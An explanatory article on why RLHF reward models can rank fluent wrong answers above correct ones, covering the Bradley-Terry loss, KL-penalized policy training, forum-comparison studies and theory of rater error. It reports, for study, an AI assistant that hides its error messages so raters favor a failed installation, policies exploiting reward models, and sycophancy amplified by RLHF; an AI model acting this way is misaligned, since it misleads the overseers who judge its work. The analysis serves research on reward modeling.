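# Why reward models can rank fluent wrong answers above correct ones

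## How preference comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a single number. The language model then learns to write answers that get high numbers. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and it soon became a standard part of training chatbots. However, a reward model can score a fluent, well-organized answer that contains a mistake above a plain answer that is right.

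Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, and a reward model scores two answers. The short answer is "About eight minutes and twenty seconds." The long answer opens with a friendly sentence, gives the distance (about 150 million kilometers) and the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometers per second), shows the division on its own line, gets 500 seconds, and concludes in bold type that the light takes just over five minutes. Only the last step is wrong, since 500 seconds is eight minutes and twenty seconds. To rank the short answer higher, the reward model has to encode the correct time or redo the conversion, and then weigh the error more heavily than the explanation, layout and tone, which usually do make an answer better. Whether it does depends on the comparisons it learned from.

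### From a choice to a score

RLHF starts with a base model, a network that has learned only to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers first train it on example prompts paired with good responses, until it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the InstructGPT recipe, which used about 10,000 examples for this step, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the final reinforcement learning.

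Developers collect comparisons partly because good examples, though they already work for training, are expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two more reasons in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's textbook. Qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to imitate, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

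The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ, and a rater says which are better. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. Raters often record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* notes that the developers reduced each rating to a binary choice before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" became the same label. Meta tried to keep the strength of preference in Llama 2 by requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences, but dropped the idea in Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

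The label also records only that the chosen answer beat the one next to it, and Lambert notes that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Even when the label is right, it doesn't record why the answer won. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater rightly preferred GPT-4's answer, but that answer was also longer (33 words against two), written in full sentences and included a polite caveat. A reward model that had learned "longer is better" would fit this pair just as well as one that had learned the president's name.

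To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that produces one number from the network's internal state at the end of the text. Given a prompt and an answer A, the output is a score, r(A). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

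Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs toward 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that, partway through training, the short answer about sunlight scores 1.2 and the long one 2.0. The difference is −0.8, and sigmoid(−0.8) is about 0.31, so the reward model predicts that a rater would pick the short answer 31% of the time. If the rater picked the short answer, the loss is −log(0.31), or about 1.17, and the update raises that answer's score relative to the long one's. If the rater picked the long answer, the loss is only 0.37, and a smaller update widens the existing gap. The calculation doesn't include correctness, which can affect the scores only through the raters'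 choices, or through what the network already encodes about the world when that helps predict those choices.

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 7.0. The difference is still −0.8, so the prediction and the loss do not change. They also stay the same if every answer to the sunlight question gains 5 points while every answer to some other question loses 3, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Preference data therefore determine the differences between scores within a prompt, but not their overall level. A score of 7.0 does not mean that an answer is good or probably true, or that it is better than an answer that scores 2.0 on another question. Any fair test of a reward model has to compare answers to the same prompt.

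Liu and colleagues work through a simplified version in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Fitting the reward model is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature that never differs within a pair gets no weight from the data. When two features always differ together, the data can't separate their weights. If the correct answer in every pair were also longer by the same amount, the data would determine only the combined weight of correctness and length. Real reward models are large networks rather than weighted sums of a few named features, but they also can't learn from comparisons missing from the data.

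### Training the policy on the score

In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the model whose answers the reward model scores. Developers do not simply maximize the score, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in and a policy that drifts far enough will find text that scores well for bad reasons. They maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the reference is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's habits have moved from the reference's. One can estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and checking how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference. Text that the reference would almost never have written makes the penalty large. The number β sets the price of drifting: a high β keeps the policy close to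 where it started, and a low β lets it chase reward.

Both Lambert and Liu et al. derive the exact solution to this objective. The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the policy can choose only between the two sunlight answers, the reference writes the long, wrong one 10% of the time, and the scores are still 1.2 and 2.0. The optimal policy then writes the wrong answer about 20% of the time with β = 1 and about 86% of the time with β = 0.2. The scoring error is the same in both cases, but the lower β gives the scores more weight relative to the reference.

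Real training only approximates that solution, and most of the early large RLHF systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO makes an answer's words more probable if it scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below. PPO also limits each update. Once a word's probability has changed by a set fraction since the policy wrote the answer, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. The cycle then repeats with new answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular successor, drops the value model and compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

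Best-of-n uses the same scores without training the policy. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Researchers like this method because it isolates the reward model's influence. If the policy gives the wrong sunlight answer one time in ten, 16 draws will include it at least once about 81% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer higher than the correct one, best-of-n will select it whenever it appears. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

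Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues show that DPO's loss comes from the same Bradley-Terry formula and KL-penalized objective, with the policy's own probabilities replacing the reward model's score. Anything the preference pairs leave ambiguous for a reward model is therefore also ambiguous for DPO.

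### Correctness, approval and score

Three facts about the long sunlight answer are easy to confuse. First, it is incorrect, no matter who reads it. Second, some share of raters would still choose it over the short answer. This share is its approval, which depends on what the raters know and how carefully they check. Third, the reward model gives it a score, which amounts to a prediction of approval, fitted on other pairs.

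A reward model can score a wrong answer above a correct one for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that most raters miss the slip. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will then score the wrong answer higher, and more labels from the same raters will only reinforce the error. The second is that the reward model generalizes badly from sound judgments. Most raters would catch the slip, but the model still favors the long answer because an explanation nearly always beat a bare number in its training pairs. More pairs that set a flawed explanation against a correct bare number, labeled by the same raters, could well fix this problem.

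In both cases, r(wrong) is greater than r(correct) for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model therefore predicts a probability above one half that a rater will choose the wrong answer. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on preference pairs held back from training, but this will not reliably expose the failure. Raters also label these pairs, so the check measures agreement with their approval, and where they miss an error, it counts the mistaken ranking as a success.

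Lambert asks which of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question with no correct answer for a score to depart from. Scoring a full, accurate explanation above a terse accurate one isn't a failure either. When a question does have a correct answer and someone can label responses as right or wrong, developers can also train on those labels directly. Outcome reward models, used mostly for mathematics, learn from such labels instead of raters' preferences.

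### Where preference rewards remain in use

Since late 2024, a growing share of reinforcement learning has replaced learned preferences with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. In the coding-agent stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, the reward is 1 if the model's work passes all of a task's tests and 0 otherwise, regardless of formatting.

Such checks need something to check against, which many chatbot requests don't provide. *RRC* (2026) tests ways of turning a reward model's judgments into training signals. It uses open-ended tasks because reward models, not verifiable rules, have to supply the reward there. Developers have mostly responded by using both reward models and verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that made verifiable rewards famous, finished its training with a mix of checkable reasoning problems and reward models for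 general preferences, as Lambert describes. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on verifiable rewards first, then on software engineering tasks, and then ran RLHF as a separate stage to improve how it follows instructions and how it comes across in conversation. *Rufus-Air* also has an RLHF stage, which uses an existing open reward model and no new human labels.

The practice has continued through 2026. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released both the language model and the reward model it had used for RLHF. For the larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company trained several specialist "teacher" models and merged their skills into one model. The alignment teacher learned mainly through RLHF on newly collected preferences. The smaller model, Lightning, had lighter training that used supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards,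 without a preference stage. These models are all open. The developers of the leading closed models have not published their full training methods, so it is hard to tell from outside how much they still rely on preferences.

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning that a language model reads the answers, writes a comparison and gives a verdict, which the training code converts into a number. This lets the model redo a division before judging. However, generative models often learn from the same labels as conventional ones. *RRC* trains a reward model of each type on the same 40,500 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public NVIDIA dataset, though the generative one also learns from the raters' written reasons. The RLHF data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combine HelpSteer3 with votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Other datasets use AI raters,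 largely because they are cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI label at under a cent.

Many questions, such as those about medication, tax law or the behavior of a software library, have right answers, but when someone asks one in conversation and wants an explanation, there is usually no test or answer key for a checker to use. If a reward model trained on preference pairs grades the reply, what it learned from those pairs determines whether it gives more weight to the facts or to the presentation.

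## Model answers compared with top-voted forum answers

Forums such as Stack Overflow and Reddit contain many conversational questions that have right answers but no answer key. Because people have already answered these questions and voted on the answers, researchers can show raters a model's answer beside a popular human one and ask which is better. Programmers preferred Stack Overflow's human answers to ChatGPT's about two times in three, but raters preferred an OpenAI model's answers to Reddit's top-voted ones about as often.

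### ChatGPT on Stack Overflow

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. They drew the questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow, balancing them by popularity, age and type (conceptual, how-to or debugging). They pasted each question into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, and kept the first reply. They compared it with the accepted answer, which the person asking had marked as the solution. The accepted answer often has many votes but may not be the top-voted one.

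Two of the researchers labeled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted answers, official documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They revised their definitions until they agreed closely (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), then divided the remaining answers between them. The labeling took about 216 hours of work.

An answer counted as correct only if it had no factual, conceptual, code or terminology errors. By that standard, 52% of ChatGPT's answers were incorrect. The standard is strict, since one misused term fails an answer that solves the problem. But most of the errors were more serious. About 54% of the incorrect answers had a conceptual error, meaning ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, one user reported that the file upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths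 and server settings, while the person who answered pointed to a missing identifier in the page's HTML. Faulty code appeared in 28% of the incorrect answers, but it seldom looked broken because only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors. Most were wrong logic or calls to functions that did something else or did not exist.

The researchers also found that 77% of the answers were verbose, with repetition, irrelevant material or unnecessary background. ChatGPT made errors in 45% of its answers to the most viewed questions and 58% of its answers to the least viewed. Kabir and colleagues did not grade the accepted answers in the same way, so the study gives no human error rate to compare with ChatGPT's 52%.

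Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then took part in a user study. Each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with the accepted ones on a set of eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The two answers appeared in the same fonts and layout. Participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They each completed about five questions, which produced 56 pairs of ratings.

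The twelve participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers 4.4 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, with no significant difference in comprehensiveness. However, they failed to recognize ChatGPT's incorrect answers as incorrect 39% of the time. Seven participants attributed this to ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations. One participant said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although a statistical test found no link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it.

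When participants did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But five of the eight ChatGPT answers (63%) were wrong to begin with, so people choosing without regard to correctness would have picked wrong answers at a rate not far below 77%, and about 20 choices are too few to tell the difference. Participants also guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so their existing opinions of ChatGPT could have affected their choices.

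Kabir and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. It answered six correctly and made similar kinds of errors on the other 15. Because they picked only questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, 15 out of 21 is not GPT-4's overall error rate. But if GPT-4 had failed at the same rate on all the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, it would have made errors on about 37% of the full set, even if it had got everything else right.

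ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Current chatbots write much better code, so neither figure applies to them. The finding about readers may hold for longer, because it depends on how hard errors are to spot, not on how often they occur.

### Reddit's highest-voted answers

On the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI used its questions to train and test WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted sources before writing an answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between model answers. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and chose the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n. Raters preferred the chosen answer to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time, with ties counted as half.

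To make this comparison fair, the researchers removed the citations from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit answers seldom have any, and hired new raters who had never seen the project's detailed instructions. They still trusted another comparison more, in which raters 56% of the time preferred WebGPT's answers to answers people had written using the same web browser. Both sets of answers in that comparison had references and were written in a similar style.

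In the Reddit comparison, raters had no references to check, and Nakano and colleagues note that judging facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. The instructions were brief, so it is unclear what raters were rewarding. WebGPT's style still differed from Reddit's, and some Reddit answers relied on links that raters were told not to open. The human answers also varied in quality, since many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

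The 69% therefore measures raters' approval, not how many of the winning answers were true. The researchers did not directly measure how often WebGPT invented facts on ELI5, because raters had trouble spotting the subtle cases. They tested it instead on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions built around common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, more often than GPT-3's but less often than people's. These questions are harder than most on ELI5, so the 75% doesn't apply there, but it shows that the system raters preferred could still be wrong fairly often.

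Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts with degrees across seven fields to compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, which had no web access). The questions came from ELI5 and from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum for history. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. On average, they preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time.

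That average hides large differences between fields. GPT-3 won 90% of the comparisons in economics and law, 65% in physics, about half in biology and chemistry, and only 24% in history. Most fields had just ten pairs, and some had only one expert, so the 90% for law means that one person preferred the model's answer nine times out of ten. The history questions were the most complex, and people had put a lot of work into answering them, with by far the longest answers at 356 words on average.

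Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of their experts' reasons with 50 written by WebGPT's raters. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the WebGPT raters 20 times. The experts were also twice as likely to choose an answer for its completeness, while the WebGPT raters more often chose one for its conciseness or specific detail. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow. The two groups had judged answers to different questions, which could explain some of the gap.

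Experts did not always base their preference on accuracy. One question was why people go bald on top but not at the sides. The Reddit answer described a single theory about scalp tension, while GPT-3's answer mentioned hormones as well as sun exposure and other environmental factors. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered more causes, but pointed out that both answers left out genetics.

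### Why the comparisons disagree

| Study | Model | Human answers | Judges | Model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Accepted, Stack Overflow | 12 programmers who could run code | 35% |
| Nakano and colleagues | WebGPT | Highest-voted, ELI5 | Contractors without references | 69% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3 | Highly upvoted, ELI5 and AskHistorians | 13 experts in seven fields | 62% |

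The Stack Overflow participants had an advantage because they could test answers. All twelve copied code from at least one answer into an editor and tried it, which isn't possible with an explanation of why people go bald. The human answers also differed, since an accepted Stack Overflow answer has solved at least one person's problem, while a top-voted ELI5 answer only needs more votes than the others in its thread. The subject alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because the computing expert in Xu et al.'s study preferred GPT-3's answers 60% of the time, though those questions asked for explanations of technology rather than working code. The studies differed in their models, judges, sources and questions, so we can't tell from them how much each difference mattered.

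The comparisons also give little evidence about reward models, because they record which answers people chose, not how a reward model would have scored the same two answers. WebGPT comes closest, since its reward model picked each answer from 64 candidates, but that doesn't show how it would have scored the Reddit answer. ChatGPT could have made its errors on Stack Overflow questions without a faulty reward, since a model that doesn't understand a question will often get it wrong, however its developers trained it.

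### Reward scores for human and model answers

Anthropic compared its models' replies with those of paid writers and also examined the reward scores. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired writers with good track records to compose conversations in which an assistant behaves close to ideally. The researchers removed the final replies and had their models write replacements. To avoid picking flattering examples, they generated 17 replies from each model and used the one the reward model ranked in the middle.

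Raters preferred the main model's replies over the writers' replies 56% of the time, and those of a second model, trained only to be helpful, 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers, because they thought many of the writers' prompts were easy and few resembled requests for which someone would really need an assistant.

The reward model usually scored the models' replies higher than the writers' replies. The researchers suggest that this gap may largely reflect overfitting, rather than a preference for polished machine writing over more substantive human writing. Reinforcement learning had trained the models to raise their reward scores, and the writers had no such training, so the writers' replies could be just as good and still score lower.

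One of the writers' conversations was about the origin of "gaol", an old spelling of "jail". The writer traced it to the Medieval Latin "gabiola" and the Old French "gayole". The model confidently gave "gaolium" and "gaolie" instead, and added that people still use the word for low-security prisons. Bai and colleagues say the reply contains subtle mistakes that most readers would struggle to detect without a reference book. They conclude that human feedback stops penalizing errors properly once they are subtle enough, and that the model's incentives may then stop matching what its developers want. They give this as a reason not to rely on human feedback to make models honest.

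The example shows how this could happen, but not how often. The researchers present it without reporting how raters voted or how the reward model scored the two replies. Another of their observations supports the general point. Raters often preferred replies with broken web links, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful and could have found the error with one click.

The same paper has a clearer example of a reward model favoring polished but misleading writing, although it doesn't involve forum answers. Anthropic tested its reward model on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model chose the better reply 86% of the time, while people had averaged 75% in another group's test. In three cases, however, it was confidently wrong, each time preferring a thorough, well-written but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance.

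In the worst of the three, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply apologizes for not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other explains the Electoral College in several neat paragraphs, but leaves out senators when counting electors, gives the total as 270 instead of 538, and says a candidate needs at least 250 votes to win instead of 270. The reward model strongly preferred the second reply.

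Bai and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the training data. In the final stage of training, the reward model had seen only comparisons between replies written by models, which Anthropic kept collecting as its models improved. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading reply themselves, so it was probably unlike anything in those comparisons. This is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that many raters might also have preferred the election explanation, since the alternative was an apology that gave no answer. In that case, the reward model predicted their approval correctly. Asking raters to compare the same two replies would help to separate the two explanations. A more direct test of the failure would also replace the apology with a short correct answer.

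### Forum votes as preference labels

Forum votes can also serve as training data. If one answer to a question has more votes than another, the two form a preference pair that the developer doesn't have to pay anyone to label. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used votes this way in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They first trained a reward model on millions of examples from Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow), Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on the much smaller set of paid comparisons. The reward models in Bai et al. also went through this first stage, so they had already been trained on plenty of human-written text before the final stage. This somewhat weakens the explanation that human writing was unfamiliar to them.

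Votes depend on more than correctness. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) cite research showing that an answer's position and presentation affect how many votes it gets, and that already popular answers tend to attract more votes. Kabir and colleagues cite studies in which Stack Overflow users favored posts with step-by-step instructions, several solutions and a positive tone. Kabir and colleagues' own participants liked much the same qualities in ChatGPT's answers. Votes do carry some information about quality. When Xu and colleagues showed their experts two human answers, the experts chose the one with more votes 62% of the time, but only 50% of the time in physics and 40% in computing.

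Askell and colleagues found a sign that the order of forum answers can mislead a reward model. In the extra training stage, they trained one reward model to rank higher-voted answers above lower-voted ones, and another only to match each answer with the label "good" or "bad". The second did better on other tasks after later training, by about five percentage points when that training used 500 pairs and two points when it used 5,000. They think the first had probably learned a detailed ranking specific to the forums and then had to unlearn it.

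At Microsoft, Rosset and colleagues tested what happens when votes are the only source of labels. They collected 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and trained a small reward model, with about 220 million parameters, to score higher-voted answers above lower-voted ones. In place of the Bradley-Terry loss they used

loss = max(0, m − [r(more votes) − r(fewer votes)])

where m, the margin, is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two vote counts. If one answer has 100 votes and the other 10, m is 1, and the loss falls to zero once the scores are at least one point apart. For 20 votes against 10, a gap of 0.3 is enough. The more lopsided the vote, the further apart the scores have to be.

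This reward model made the opposite mistake to the one in the election example. It gave ChatGPT's answers low scores, although human annotators preferred them to the top-voted human answers by 57% to 43%. Rosset and colleagues suggest three causes: ChatGPT writes in a different style from forum users, votes are noisy, and Stack Exchange has few clearly off-topic answers for a reward model to learn from.

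However, the annotators' preference does not measure correctness. Kabir et al. found errors in about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions, so some of the low scores may have been deserved. That would probably have been luck, because the reward model had not been trained to recognize a chatbot's errors. If the low scores were caused by an unfamiliar style, correct answers would have received them too.

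To fix this, the researchers added pairs of answers that each demonstrate one principle. For relevance, they paired an answer with a popular answer to a different but related question. For grounding, they paired a ChatGPT answer that drew on search results with one that did not, and later added pairs in which one answer relied on irrelevant passages. For truthfulness, they had a language model break an answer into separate claims, corrupt each claim while keeping it believable, and join the results into fluent prose. For thoroughness, they had a language model combine the two most popular answers to a question, then paired the result with a less popular human answer. They checked samples with human annotators and dropped any type of pair for which the annotators chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

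The test used several language models' answers to 500 difficult research questions, and at least three people judged each pair of answers. The reward model trained only on votes agreed with the majority 38% of the time, worse than chance. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the reward model agreed with them on only 28% of those pairs. Adding the relevance pairs to the training data did not raise overall agreement (34%). Agreement rose to 57% when the training data also included the first grounding pairs, and to 67% with the full set, slightly above the 65% GPT-4 reached as a judge. The grounding pairs were the first training data to include answers written by a language model, which suggests that much of the problem was the lack of such answers in the earlier data.

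The thoroughness pairs may have created a new problem, because the preferred answer is always machine-written and the rejected one human-written. A reward model can therefore get every pair right by recognizing machine prose. When the researchers trained a larger, seven-billion-parameter reward model on the full set, it scored the combined answer above the more popular of its two human sources 99% of the time. They saw signs that large reward models can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers. To counter this, they had GPT-4 score the answers and replaced the fixed margin with the difference between its scores for each pair, after which the rate fell to 59%.

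## What theory predicts a reward model will learn from imperfect judgments

Comparisons like these can show that a reward model scores a wrong answer too high, but they rarely show why, because several faults would produce the same ranking. Simple calculations help distinguish the faults by showing what each one requires and what a developer would have to change to reverse the ranking.

In a 2023 conference talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can take the result further from what developers want. Developers want true and useful answers but can't compute truth or usefulness directly, so they optimize a proxy, a stand-in that tracks the real goal only within limits. For the sunlight question, the chain runs from whether an answer is true, to whether a rater believes it, to which answer the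 rater picks, to the score, to what the policy writes. *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, an account of the talk in the newsletter Interconnects, adds another link, the developers' assumption that labelers in a controlled setting want the same things as the people who will use the chatbot.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) covers both mistaken approval and bad generalization from sound labels, the two problems described earlier. These problems have four candidate causes. Raters may miss the mistake. The reward model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without making an answer good. The training data may have a coverage gap, meaning they lack the kind of comparison in question. Or the reward model may lack the facts it needs to judge the answer.

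### Raters who miss the mistake

Suppose a rater compares the long, wrong sunlight answer with the short, correct one. The rater spots the mistake with probability d, and then always picks the correct answer. Otherwise, the rater picks the polished answer with probability s. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability

P(wrong preferred) = (1 − d)s

If d is 0.3 and s is 0.8, this comes to 0.56. With enough labels, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference equal to the log-odds of that probability (log here is the natural logarithm):

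r(wrong) − r(correct) = log(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

The wrong answer scores higher whenever (1 − d)s is more than one half. Setting it equal to one half and solving for d gives the threshold:

d = 1 − 1/(2s)

When s is 0.8, the threshold is 0.375, so raters who catch one mistake in three still prefer the wrong answer more often than not. If raters always choose the polished answer when they miss the mistake, catching half of all mistakes produces a tie. If s is one half or less, they never prefer the wrong answer more often than not, even if they catch no mistakes. These values are illustrative, and studies of raters provide measured ones.

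More labels from the same raters make the result worse. The chance that a majority favors the correct answer falls from about 10% with 100 labels on this pair to less than one in 10,000 with 1,000 labels. Taking a majority vote among three raters also makes it worse, raising the wrong answer's share from 56% to 59%.

Random slips shrink the correct answer's lead but needn't reverse it. If 80% of raters would choose the correct answer and one label in five is flipped by accident, the correct answer still wins 68% of the time, and more labels make its lead easier to measure. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise distinguishes random label noise, much of which neural networks can tolerate, from systematic errors, which push the scores in one direction and aren't removed by standard training. If the share of raters who prefer an answer shifts from 50% to 53%, the fitted score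 difference moves by about 0.12. When that shift recurs across a class of prompts, it gives one kind of answer a steady advantage.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, raters see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose according to the value they expect. If the same events always look the same to the raters, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns how good the result looks to them. Suppose raters value a correct answer at 3 and a wrong one at 0, and think the long sunlight answer is 90% likely to be correct and the short one 70%. They will choose as if the answers were worth 2.7 and 2.1, and the reward model will learn a gap of 0.6 in favor of the wrong one.

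Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A rater who assumes that no error message means success will prefer a failed installation whose error is hidden to one whose error is shown. A similar problem arises with written answers, because raters can read the whole text but may not know the facts it describes. Lang and colleagues also consider correcting for the raters' beliefs. This sometimes recovers the true reward, but it requires knowing what the raters believe, and even then the comparisons can leave the reward ambiguous enough to allow very bad policies.

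If rater error is the cause, a new group of similar raters should also favor the wrong answer. Giving them a reference book or more time should reverse their choice once d passes the threshold. Casper and colleagues expect better methods to reduce careless mistakes, but they are less hopeful about questions that people can't judge well even with full information and plenty of time.

### Raters who disagree

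Real raters differ in how often they catch mistakes (d) and how often they choose the polished answer when they miss one (s). If 30% of raters caught every mistake and the rest caught none, the wrong answer would still win 56% of the time and get the same score. This would be easier to fix, though, because a developer could identify the careful raters and rely on them. The wrong answer wins more often if the raters who miss mistakes are also the ones who like polish most. Suppose half the raters catch 60% of mistakes and otherwise choose the polished answer 60% of the time, while the other half catch nothing and always choose the polished answer. The averages of d and s are still 0.3 and 0.8, but the wrong answer now wins 62% of the time.

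One common correction gives each rater a reliability parameter. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the parameter multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model treats an unreliable rater's choices as closer to random. But a positive multiplier can't reverse a preference, so the model would treat someone who regularly falls for polish as a noisy judge of truth, even though that person's errors all favor polished answers. A rater may also be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, and some newer models let the parameter vary with the type of prompt.

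In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input "hidden context", including who the rater was. They prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned ranking matches the answers' average value to the raters. When raters miss a mistake, that condition fails because the oversight benefits only the wrong answer.

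Siththaranjan and colleagues also show more generally that when the data cover all pairs equally, the learned ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average chance of beating the others. This can put a wrong answer first even if most raters prefer the right one when they compare the two. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the short, correct sunlight answer to the long, wrong one. A third answer, both short and wrong, loses to the long, wrong one 90% of the time but to the short, correct one only 70% of the time. On average, the correct answer wins 62.5% of its comparisons and the long, wrong one wins 67.5%, so the long, wrong one gets the higher score. More labels won't fix this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

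Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can also rank the less valuable option first. Casper and colleagues give the example of one option that raters always value at 1 and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merits. The first option wins 60% of the time, although the second is worth 4 on average.

Some mistakes are easier to spot than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes answers that either endorse a user's false belief or correct it. It shows that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers get a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them is positive. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The average log-odds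 is about −0.21, so the correcting answers score higher on average, even though the endorsing answer still scores higher in nine of the ten pairs.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor answers that endorse the user's view because endorsement seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. A rater who shares the misconception would miss the mistake and also think the correct answer was wrong. The researchers therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers.

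*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a more hopeful result. Under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the developer's model of the person, so a nearly accurate model of raters gives a nearly accurate reward. But a small error can still reverse a close ranking. In the first sunlight calculation, a difference of only 0.24 was enough to put the wrong answer first.

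### Polish as a shortcut

Even if raters always chose the correct answer, the reward model could learn from their choices to give more weight to polish than to correctness. Suppose it adds 1.0 for polish and 0.6 for correctness. A polished, wrong answer then scores 1.0 and a plain, correct one scores 0.6, so the reward model ranks the wrong answer first. It also predicts that a rater will choose the wrong answer about 60% of the time, since sigmoid(0.4) ≈ 0.60.

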